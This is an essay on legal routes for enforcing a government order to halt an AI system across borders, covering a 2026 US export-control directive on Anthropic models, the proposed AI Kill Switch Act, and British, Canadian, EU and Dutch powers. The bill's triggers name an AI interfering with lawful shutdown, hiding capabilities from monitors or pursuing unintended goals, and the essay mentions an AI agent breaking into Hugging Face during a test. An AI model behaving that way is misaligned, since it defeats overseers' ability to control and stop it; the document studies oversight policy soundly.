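# Enforcing an AI halt order across borders: recognition, legal assistance and matching orders by allies

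## What a halt order is and why it stops at the border

A halt order is a binding government order to an AI developer or data centre to stop training, running or releasing an AI system. US legislators have begun drafting such powers for emergencies in which a system behaves dangerously. The main difficulty is that the government giving the order, the issuing state, can send in officials, seize machines and arrest people only on its own territory, while a large AI project may have computers in one country, staff in another and contracts under the law of a third. Allied governments and courts in those countries could extend the order to their own territory. How much of the project stops depends on whether they do so, by what legal means and how quickly.

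### Training, running and access

An order to stop training ends a training run, the computation that produces a model, which is often spread over many thousands of chips for weeks or months. A run of that size fills whole buildings, so officials can usually find it, but they have to reach every building involved. After the run stops, the developer still has the half-finished model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), and anyone with the latest copy and enough chips can resume training.

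An order to stop running a model applies to inference, the use of a trained model. Inference needs far fewer machines than training. One copy of the weights in one foreign data centre is enough to keep the model in service, so the order has to reach every copy.

Orders to stop access are milder. The model may keep running, but the developer must cut off some or all of its users. How well this works depends on who holds the weights. If only the developer has them and customers use the model over the internet, the developer can cut off users worldwide in an hour or so. Once the developer has published the weights, it can no longer cut off access, so an order against release is useful only before publication.

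### The directive of 12 June 2026

The closest real case to a halt order was a US export-control directive that restricted access to two AI models. Anthropic, an American AI developer, received it at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the same week it put one of the models, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. The other, Mythos 5, is the same underlying model with some safeguards against misuse removed, and Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department, which administers most US export controls, gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026).

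ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* traces the directive to security concerns that arose after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to look for software flaws and write attacks on them. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. It argued that other companies' publicly available models could find the same flaws, and complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence. But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

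Anthropic complied all the same, and switched both models off for all customers that day. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, nobody had ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it had to block everyone to be sure of blocking foreigners.

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of approved users. DW describes them as American cybersecurity firms, while *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes them as government organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. His letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the company's need for a licence for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". Stanciuc (2026) reported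 in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also promised officials wider early access to new models. Customers began regaining access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after eighteen days of controls.

This looks like a halt order that worked worldwide without help from any ally. No foreign court or police force was involved, yet users in Canada lost the models at the same moment as users in California. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian staff, has since sued the US government over the loss. The order worked because one company held the weights, controlled all access to the models and chose to obey, and another case might lack those conditions. Shutting out every foreign national also shut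 out the citizens of every ally, which is unlikely to make those governments more willing to help next time.

The directive also did not stop any training. Anthropic kept the weights and remained free to work on new models. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a general rule of this type might make it illegal to develop such models at all, because so many foreigners work at the leading laboratories. US export law does treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. But whether such a rule stopped training would depend on who was on the team, and a team made up entirely of US citizens could continue.

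### The powers Washington has and the powers it is considering

Export controls are the only tool the United States has so far used on a particular frontier model, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the June directive the first known instance. They are quick because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first writing a general rule. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and Mondaq notes that the department is using them more often. Export controls also follow goods and technology after they leave the country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department issued an interim rule in November against Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in data centres overseas. But export controls require a transfer.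 Washington could forbid a developer to send weights or technical help to a site abroad, but it would struggle to classify a training run in Virginia, by Americans for an American company, as an export.

Emergency economic powers have a related weakness. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the statute behind most US sanctions, a president who declares a national emergency can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An AI company's foreign investors, landlords or customers might have such an interest. But the emergency must arise from a threat whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States, so a president who used the act against an American company's own model would have to explain to a court why the danger was foreign.

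The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, comes closest to a true halt power. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would apply to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at market prices, and to companies that sell access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Those companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down.

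The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident is covered if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its capabilities from a monitoring mechanism, pursues in the real world a goal that its developer did not intend, or through unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The company would then have to preserve the weights, warn its users and confirm that it had complied, and officials would check, on site if necessary. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. If it defied the order, it could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, but only after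 notice and a hearing.

The list of things the Secretary could stop does not include training. The order "may include" the listed steps, so the list is not exhaustive, and a bold Secretary might try to extend it to training. The definitions weigh against this, because a model still in training has no customers or revenue. The trigger also has a gap, because an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the event just before the bill, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models, began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model. As of 26 November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January.

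A more drastic pair of bills does cover training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed to pause the development of systems that take more than 10^25 computing operations to train, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023, until a federal review process is in place. According to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026), the maximum penalty is twenty years in prison. Both bills are in committee.

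The administration has preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to show the government new models before release and expressly created no licensing power. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. The original text set no firm deadlines and named no consequences for a company that fell short, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials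 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also have met by then. These commitments do not let the government order anyone to stop.

### Why the order stops at the border

If Congress passed a law covering training by American companies anywhere in the world, the law itself would probably be permitted under international law, but attempts by US officials to enforce it abroad would not.

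The classic authority is the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* put in at Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested and tried the French officer who had been on watch. France protested that Turkey had no right to judge what a Frenchman did on a French ship in international waters. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote went to Turkey. The court held that a state has wide freedom to apply its laws and courts to events outside its territory so long as it acts at home, as Turkey did when it arrested the officer in port. But unless some rule or treaty permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

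Later courts and scholars have disagreed about how much freedom the first half of that ruling gives states. The second half has held up far better, between friendly states as well as rivals. When Israeli agents seized the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, the United Nations Security Council asked Israel to make reparation to Argentina, although few governments doubted that Eichmann deserved a trial. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act includes the same limit, allowing officials to investigate outside the United States only "consistent with applicable law".

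The issuing state can pressure the company to stop its work abroad by fining the parent, seizing its domestic assets, withdrawing its licences and prosecuting any managers who are in the country. This pressure is strong for a developer with most of its business in the United States. It weakens if the managers think the model is worth more than the fines, if a foreign partner owns the machines, or if someone abroad who holds the passwords refuses to comply.

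### An invented case

A US developer is training one model at three sites, in Virginia, the Netherlands and Japan. Each site holds a current copy of the weights, so any one of them could continue the run alone, but more slowly. The developer rents its machines under a cloud contract governed by English law. Its chief engineer, who can control all three sites remotely, lives in Toronto. At hour zero, the US government orders the developer to halt the run. Assume that Congress has already passed a statute covering training, so the order is clearly valid in the United States.

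If the developer and its engineer both obey, the engineer types a few commands and the allies have little to do. Enforcement becomes hard if either refuses. Federal agents can then enter the Virginia site and cut the power, but the Dutch and Japanese sites keep running. Agents who found a working administrator's console in Virginia might try to shut down the other two sites from there, but lawyers disagree about whether such a remote command counts as an exercise of power on foreign soil. The cloud company may be willing to shut the system down but still fear that an English court would hold it liable for breach of contract. No American officer can arrest the engineer in Toronto.

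Allies could close these gaps in several ways.

| Route | What it means | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | An ally's court or authority gives the US order legal effect at home | A Dutch court enforces the order against the Dutch site |
| Matching order | An ally orders the same thing under its own law | Tokyo orders the Japanese site to stop |
| Mutual legal assistance | Police and prosecutors help a US criminal case, usually under a treaty | Dutch police seize servers as evidence |
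| Extradition | An ally hands over a person for trial | Canada sends the engineer to the United States |
| Clauses agreed in advance | Treaties, licences or contracts settle the response beforehand | The cloud contract lets the provider cut service when a halt order arrives |

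## Why foreign courts will not enforce the order

A government that asked a foreign court to enforce a halt order would almost certainly lose. Under the public-law rule, courts do not enforce another state's penal, tax or other governmental orders. They do routinely give effect to foreign judgments in private disputes, which is why recognition looks like the easiest of these routes. A supplier who wins a debt case in New York, for example, can usually collect the money in London.

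*Dicey, Morris & Collins*, the standard English textbook on cross-border disputes, states that no action may be brought to enforce, "either directly or indirectly", a "penal, revenue or other public law of a foreign State". The leading modern decision on what this covers is the UK Supreme Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP (in special administration) and others* (2023). The word "indirectly" prevents a state from suing through someone else, or under a private-law label, when its real aim is to give its own law effect abroad. The rule bars only enforcement, so a judge may still take account of a foreign public law as a fact when it bears on a private dispute, which matters a good deal for contracts.

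### From penalties to state secrets

The penal branch is the oldest. Its modern test comes from two 1892 appeals, *Huntington v Attrill* in the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, and a parallel case in the U.S. Supreme Court. The judges held that a law is penal in the relevant sense if it punishes a wrong against the state. Collis Huntington had lent money to a New York company whose director, Henry Attrill, signed a false certificate about its capital. A New York statute made such directors personally liable to the company's creditors, and Huntington won a judgment under it. He tried to enforce the judgment against Attrill in Ontario and against Attrill's shares in Maryland. Attrill argued that the judgment was a penalty, and the courts in both places refused to enforce it. Huntington won both appeals because the statute compensated a private creditor.

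So Huntington got his money, but the test that helped him would defeat a government. The U.S. Supreme Court had already refused Wisconsin, which held a judgment against a Louisiana insurance company for a fine under Wisconsin law and wanted the Court to make the company pay. The daily fines in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would meet the same objection if Washington tried to collect them from a developer's bank account in London. (Treaties do make some foreign forfeiture orders enforceable, but those take property connected with a crime.)

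In *Government of India v Taylor* (1955), India claimed income tax from a British-registered company that had sold its business in India and was being wound up. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim simply because it was for a foreign tax, even though the two governments had good relations.

The US government has lost in English courts on the same principle. The Court of Appeal discussed two examples in *Government of the Islamic Republic of Iran v The Barakat Gallery Ltd* (2007). In the first, US tax officials had served a notice of levy on goods aboard an American ship. The notice gave them an immediate right to the goods under US law, but an English court refused to hand the goods over. In the second, the US government had a civil judgment for money that a defendant had pledged to guarantee his appearance at a criminal trial. The English judges refused to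 enforce it because they saw it as enforcement of criminal law despite its civil form.

It was long uncertain whether the rule goes beyond penalties and taxes, and *Attorney-General of New Zealand v Ortiz* (1984) did not settle it. New Zealand wanted the return of a Maori carving that a dealer had exported illegally and the collector George Ortiz had put up for auction in London. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning said that a law confiscating exported artworks was an exercise of sovereign authority, which English courts would not enforce beyond the foreign state's borders. The other two judges instead called the law penal. The House of Lords decided the case on the narrower ground that, under New Zealand's statute, the state became owner only when officials seized the carving, which they never had. The Lords expressly took no position on the wider question.

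In 1988 the High Court of Australia decided the case that comes closest to a halt order. The British government had asked Australian courts to stop publication of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright, a retired British intelligence officer living in Australia. It relied on private law, arguing that Wright had broken duties of confidence he owed to his former employer. Six of the judges held that the private-law basis of the claim did not matter. Britain was trying to protect its national security, an interest that only a government has, and Australian courts would not enforce the governmental interests of a foreign state.

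In this case, one close ally asked another's courts to order private people to stop doing something on security grounds, and lost. A halt order would be more urgent than a claim over a memoir, but the Australian reasoning depended on whose interest the claim served, not on how serious the danger was. A graver emergency would strengthen the case against enforcing a halt order, because the order would be more plainly governmental.

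Other courts approached Britain's memoir cases differently. In *Attorney General for England & Wales v Brandon Book Publishers Ltd* (1987), the Irish High Court refused to stop the memoirs of another former public servant because the publisher had a constitutional right to publish. A developer ordered not to release its model's weights might well raise a free-speech argument in some countries, although training a model is very different from publishing a book. In New Zealand, Sir Robin Cooke was more sympathetic to Britain, remarking in *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd* (1988) that it would seem "anachronistic" for courts to deny themselves the power to safeguard a friendly state's security. His remark is the best judicial support a government with a halt order could cite, but Britain still failed to get its injunction in that case.

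### Where the rule ends

A foreign state can bring the kind of claim that any private person could bring. Iran did so in the Barakat case, suing for antiquities recently dug up in its Jiroft region and held by a London gallery. The trial judge dismissed the claim as an attempt to enforce Iranian penal and public law. The Court of Appeal reversed him because a 1979 Iranian law had made the state the owner of antiquities not yet found. The law had therefore taken nothing from any existing owner, and Iran was asking for its own property back.

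The judges treated confiscation differently. A state that confiscates property from a private owner can claim it in England only if it has already had possession of it. This rule would defeat a halt order in which the United States passes a law making itself the owner of a dangerous model and then sues abroad for the weights. The weights already belong to the developer, so the law would be a confiscation. Federal agents could seize the copy in Virginia, but they would never have had possession of the copy in the Netherlands.

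The other main limit comes from a case brought by Denmark's tax authority, which alleged that fraudsters had obtained about £1.44 billion through 4,590 applications for refunds of tax that nobody had paid. The first judge dismissed the whole claim under the tax branch of the rule. *SKATtered Dreams* (2023), published by EAPIL, a European association of private international lawyers, notes that Britain's top court had not considered that branch since a Norwegian case reported in 1990. A lower-court judge had said the position was the same as if the defendants had broken into the authority's safe. The UK Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because the rule applies only where there is an unpaid tax demand, and the defendants had never owed Denmark any tax.

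The Supreme Court also approved a test from an earlier case, in which Equatorial Guinea had sued in England over a failed coup. Under that test, a claim fails if the state, in bringing it, is doing "an act which is of a sovereign character". Equatorial Guinea failed because defending a state and its people is one of the clearest examples of governing. A halt order fails for the same reason, since no private person has the power to issue one.

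A government might have a narrower option if the system were attacking the government's own computers. It could sue under ordinary English tort law as the owner of the threatened property and ask for an injunction, as any company could. Australian judges have allowed something similar. They let a receiver appointed by the US Federal Trade Commission sue in New South Wales to recover the proceeds of a credit card fraud, because the claim would compensate the victims. But the government would have to prove the threat to its own property, and the judges might decide, as in *Spycatcher*, that the property claim was really a security claim.

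### The rule in treaties and codes

Treaties on judgments do not change this rule. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which the United States has signed and the EU and the United Kingdom have joined, covers civil and commercial matters and excludes "revenue, customs or administrative matters". A case is not excluded merely because a government is a party, so a state that wins an ordinary contract case can use the convention. The convention also applies only to court decisions on the merits, and a halt order would probably come from a minister or an agency. If a US court backed the order with an emergency injunction, the convention would not cover the injunction, because it excludes interim measures.

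Within the EU, the Brussels Ia Regulation makes judgments from one member state enforceable in the others almost automatically. It has the same exclusion for administrative matters, and also excludes a state's liability for acts done in the exercise of state authority, so it would not help enforce a Dutch halt order in Germany. The EU's Court of Justice defines civil matters a little more broadly than English judges do. When the British tax authority claimed about £40 million from a Danish company accused of conspiring to evade British VAT, the court treated the claim as civil because the authority had used no special powers. The UK Supreme Court has said that English judges would have called the claim indirect enforcement of a tax. A halt order is an exercise of special powers, so it would fail under either approach.

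An ally would do no better asking a US court to enforce its halt order. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements. Its 1987 Restatement on foreign relations said that US courts need not enforce foreign judgments for taxes, fines or penalties. The 2018 version goes further, saying that they do not enforce such judgments unless a statute or an international agreement authorises it.

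English common law has another bar, which applies even to private claimants. Without a treaty or statute, English courts enforce a foreign judgment only if it awards a fixed sum of money, which a halt order does not. Canada's Supreme Court relaxed this rule in 2006 in *Pro Swing v Elta Golf*, a trademark dispute, accepting that Canadian courts may sometimes enforce other types of order. But it refused to enforce the US order in that case, partly because it was a contempt order and the majority thought contempt too close to criminal law. A US contempt order against the engineer in Toronto would meet the same objection.

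### Do the reasons hold in an emergency?

Lord Keith, one of the judges in the Indian tax case, offered two explanations for the rule, and English courts now prefer the one based on sovereignty. He wrote that for one state to assert its authority inside another is "contrary to all concepts of independent sovereignties", unless a treaty allows it. This reasoning applies fully to a halt order. Even if the order were urgent, the US government would be asking an English judge to use court officers to close a business because an American official had decided it should close.

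If the ally's government consented, enforcing the order would no longer be an affront to its sovereignty. But in England a minister cannot change what the courts may enforce by writing to them, and even a treaty generally needs an Act of Parliament before judges can apply it. In any case, a government ready to consent could usually act itself.

Those who argue from sovereignty often add that judges are not competent to decide such a case. The judge would have to assess secret and highly technical evidence about a foreign system within hours, or approve the order without examining the evidence. This is a real difficulty, but I would not base the rule on it. English judges routinely grant urgent freezing orders after hearing only one side, then hear the other a week or so later. They usually require the claimant to promise to pay for any loss if the order turns out to be wrong. A judge could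 handle a shutdown the same way if Washington were willing to make that promise.

Lord Keith's other explanation was that judges who enforced some foreign governments' laws and rejected others might embarrass their own government. This foreign policy concern still has support in the United States. When Canada sued tobacco companies in New York over cigarette smuggling, the federal appeals court gave weight to it in 2001 and refused to let Canada recover its lost taxes or its policing costs. The UK Supreme Court was unconvinced, noting that English judges often have to criticise foreign states, for instance in asylum and extradition cases.

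In a safety emergency, the foreign-policy argument can support either enforcing the order or refusing to. If the ally's own ministers told the court that they supported the halt, refusing to enforce it would embarrass them more than enforcing it. But a court that enforced an order from Washington would soon have to explain why it would not enforce one from Beijing against a laboratory in London. Judges have no good way to decide which governments' safety findings to trust, whereas ministers routinely make such judgments.

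The US government could also argue that refusing to hear its claim would be contrary to English public policy. In the Barakat case the judges said this would have been true of Iran's claim even if Iran had been enforcing public law. They cited a recommendation by the Institut de droit international, a long-established association of international lawyers, that courts be flexible where "the needs of international co-operation" justify it. The UK Supreme Court left the point open in 2023, and a judge could conceivably extend the exception to a catastrophe that threatened England too. But the Barakat judges relied on treaties that commit states to help each other protect their heritage, including one that more than 100 states had ratified. No comparable treaty covers AI shutdowns, so anyone planning a halt should not count on the exception.

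### What courts will do with a foreign prohibition

Although judges will not carry out a foreign public law, they may refuse to help someone break it. The leading English case is *Regazzoni v Sethia* (1958). India had banned jute exports to South Africa in protest at South Africa's treatment of Indians. A seller agreed to supply jute bags to a Swiss buyer in Genoa, and both knew that the bags would come from India and go on to South Africa. The seller failed to deliver, and the buyer sued for damages. The House of Lords rejected his claim because an English court would not enforce a contract that the parties could perform only by breaking the law of a friendly state inside that state.

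A related English doctrine, which dates from the 1920 case *Ralli Brothers*, excuses a party when performance becomes illegal in the country where it is due. Article 9(3) of the EU's Rome I Regulation on contracts, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, is similar. Under it, a court "may" give effect to the overriding mandatory laws of the country of performance if they make performance unlawful, after considering their purpose and the consequences of applying them. Courts can give less effect to other countries' prohibitions. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German court could not apply Greek pay-cut legislation as law to a teacher employed by Greece in Germany, though it could take the legislation into account as a fact.

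Prosecutors can also charge people at home for cheating a foreign government. In *Pasquantino v United States* (2005), the defendants had smuggled liquor from the United States into Canada to avoid Canadian taxes. The US Supreme Court upheld their wire fraud convictions by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the prosecution enforced an American fraud statute, even though the victim was the Canadian treasury.

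*Pasquantino* is of limited help with a halt order, because the fraud in that case deprived Canada of money and the majority treated Canada's right to the tax as property. A developer who tells Washington that a training run has stopped while it continues in Japan has deceived the US government but taken no property from it. Japanese prosecutors would need some other offence in their own law.

### The invented case in London

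Suppose the cloud company in the invented case is English, with its headquarters in London, and the developer has ignored the halt order. The Virginia site is off, but training continues at the Dutch and Japanese sites. The US government applies to the High Court in London for an order requiring the cloud company to shut those sites down.

The judge would look at the substance of the claim and see an American official using statutory emergency powers, which is a sovereign act however the lawyers plead it. No treaty provides for enforcement, and the order is not for a sum of money. The lawyers could invoke the public-policy exception, citing Barakat and Sir Robin Cooke's remark, but the United States would very probably lose. Asking for a temporary injunction would not help, because the court would still want to see a claim that it could eventually uphold.

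Suppose the cloud company switches the machines off anyway. The developer sues it in London for breach of contract, and the company pleads illegality. That defence should succeed for the machines in Virginia, because the service was due there and the halt order made it unlawful there.

The other two sites, in the Netherlands and Japan, are harder. US law is not the law of the place of performance there, so *Ralli Brothers* does not obviously apply. The company could cite *Regazzoni*, but in that case both sides had always meant to perform the contract by breaking Indian law in India. Here the parties had no unlawful purpose when they signed, and the work the US government objects to is happening outside the United States.

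An English decision from 1987 suggests how a judge might treat the halt order. President Reagan had frozen Libyan assets, including deposits at the foreign branches of American banks. A Libyan state bank had $131 million in an account at the London branch of Bankers Trust, a New York bank, and sued for the money. Bankers Trust argued that the American order barred it from paying. The High Court ordered Bankers Trust to pay, because English law governed the account and the bank could pay in London without doing anything in New York. A cloud company that invoked the halt order for its Dutch site would be making much the same argument.

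A judge would be unlikely to order the company to restart the machines, and might find a way to limit the damages if the danger proved real. But the company has to decide in the first hours, when its lawyers can tell it only that stopping may cost a great deal of money. The risk is greater where a blocking statute forbids local firms to obey the foreign order, and smaller if the contract already allows for a halt.

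If the Dutch government issued its own order under Dutch law, the company would have to obey, because Dutch courts and police enforce Dutch orders. The company would also have a good defence in London, because the service would now be illegal in the country where the company had to provide it. A matching order from Tokyo would have the same effect for the Japanese site. Washington can ask for these orders, but only the Dutch and Japanese governments can make them.

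## How allies could issue matching orders of their own

A matching order avoids the rule against enforcing another country's public law, but the ally needs a domestic law that authorizes the order. Few governments have a statute for stopping an AI system, and legislators wrote most general emergency powers with floods, epidemics or riots in mind.

### What a matching order needs

In a constitutional state, ministers need a statute that gives someone the power to close a business, even when a friendly government asks for the closure. The statute usually requires that person to find certain facts first, such as an imminent danger to life.

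An ally that issues a matching order has to make its own finding. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), an English court struck down the housing minister's refusal to allow gravel digging on farmland because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A British minister who halted a training run only because the United States had done so would face the same objection. He could rely on American evidence but would have to weigh it himself. Parliament can relax this requirement, as it did in the urgent sanctions procedure, which lets ministers sanction people whom certain allies have already sanctioned.

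The ally also needs to address its order to someone on its territory who can stop the run. That will usually be the company operating the data centre, because the developer may have no local office. The operator has staff in the building and can cut the power without needing a password.

If the operator refuses to comply, the threat of a fine may take months to work, so the power to enter the site and switch off the machines matters more on the first day. The operator must also be able to challenge the order in court, but in an emergency a statute that keeps the order in force until the judge rules is far more useful than one that suspends it.

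### The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Members of both Houses of the UK Parliament have tried to add a shutdown power to a cyber security bill, but the government has resisted. The government introduced the bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill would extend Britain's cyber security rules to data centres whose computing equipment draws at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for sites that serve only their owner, according to a briefing on Mondaq. Any site that trains a frontier model would exceed both thresholds many times over.

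Alex Sobel, a Labour MP in the UK Parliament, proposed the more detailed shutdown clause. His *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State shut down a data centre, or an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that the system had helped cause a security or operational failure in a network the Bill covers, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse shutdowns. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

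Eleven MPs supported the proposal, as did Control AI, a group campaigning for stricter AI regulation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, told followers on X that the power would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The proposal's text only partly supports him. Operators of training sites would have to prepare for a shutdown, but the system that triggers one must already be available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so a model still in training would not qualify. The failure must also affect a network covered by the British law, which rules out an emergency confined to the United States.

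The government did not endorse Sobel's clause. In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a shutdown power in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government rejected that too. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

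The second reason is a fair objection to Britain acting alone, but it is much weaker if the United States has already ordered a halt and asks Britain to close a gap. In the TechRadar article, a software company executive adds that shutting down shared infrastructure to stop one misbehaving agent would halt everything else that runs on it. That is a good reason to let ministers stop one customer's work without shutting down a whole data centre, but it matters less when one developer has rented a cluster for a single run.

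The government then proposed its own AI clause. It said on 12 October that it would explore strengthening the Bill, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), and tabled an amendment a week later. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) argues that the clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could be covered by the Bill as a "critical supplier" because a British energy company uses its model. Miller's *Cyber security* describes the clause more narrowly, as letting the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked for an example, the minister said he might have to reply in writing.

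On either account, the clause lets officials learn about a system but not stop it. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the same package would limit information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence allies, excluding Japan.

A less discussed part of the Bill may be more useful for a halt. It would let the Secretary of State direct regulated companies to take steps against national security risks, and according to Mondaq, these directions would override other legal requirements. In September the government tabled amendments to widen this power, which are listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026). One would let ministers forbid a company to use another firm's goods or services if they consider the ban necessary and proportionate. Such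 a direction could cover conduct outside the United Kingdom, and ministers could keep it secret. In urgent cases, they could also extend the power to new companies through regulations that lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them.

No one designed this for AI training, and the supplier amendment fits awkwardly because a developer renting a data centre is the operator's customer, not its supplier. The general power to direct a regulated operator fits better. Using it would still require a risk to British national security, but a model able to attack computers anywhere would probably pose one.

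The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has said that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on safety during Britain's G20 presidency. The committee would be well suited to decide on a matching order, but it has no statutory power to issue one.

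### Existing emergency powers in Britain and Canada

If an emergency came before the Bill was in force, British ministers would probably turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or when war or terrorism threatens the country's security. The monarch makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would be dangerous. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including ban an activity, so they could stop a training run. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

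The Act gives ministers broad powers that they can use quickly, but they must show that existing law is inadequate or too slow. A person who disobeys faces at most three months in prison, which would do little to deter someone who thinks a model is worth billions, so the regulations would have to authorise officials to enter the site. No government has ever used Part 2, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

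Canada's Emergencies Act applies only to the types of emergency it lists. A runaway AI system would fit best under "public welfare emergency", which covers accidents as well as floods and disease. The cabinet must also believe that no other Canadian law can deal with the situation. The cabinet can then requisition property and direct people to provide essential services they are competent to provide. On a broad reading, this would let the cabinet order the engineer in the invented case to type the commands that stop all three sites. The maximum penalty for disobeying is five years in prison.

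Canada used the Emergencies Act in 2022 against the truck convoys that blocked Ottawa and several border crossings. The cabinet declared an emergency on 14 February, and the next day it ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. The Federal Court ruled almost two years later that the declaration had been unlawful, and the Federal Court of Appeal agreed in January 2026. A review that slow would not interfere with a halt, but the rulings may make a future cabinet hesitate to use the Act.

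### The European Commission's power over models

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

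The procedure suits a product dispute better than an emergency. The Commission would normally evaluate the model, and may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. The provider ordinarily gets at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. The provider can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can suspend the decision.

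The bigger limitation is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's duties as starting with the main training run, so if the developer already sells models in Europe and plans to sell this one, the Commission could argue for a pause as a safety measure. It would have little power over a model trained in the Netherlands for use only in the United States. Article 93 also doesn't provide the Commission with staff to send into the building.

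### What the Dutch and Japanese governments could do

The Dutch government has shown that it will use an old statute in a new way. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. His order let him block or reverse major company decisions that might endanger the supply of chips, and it required no new legislation. He suspended it seven weeks later, after talks with China. The Act is meant to keep goods available, so it would be a strained legal basis for stopping a computation.

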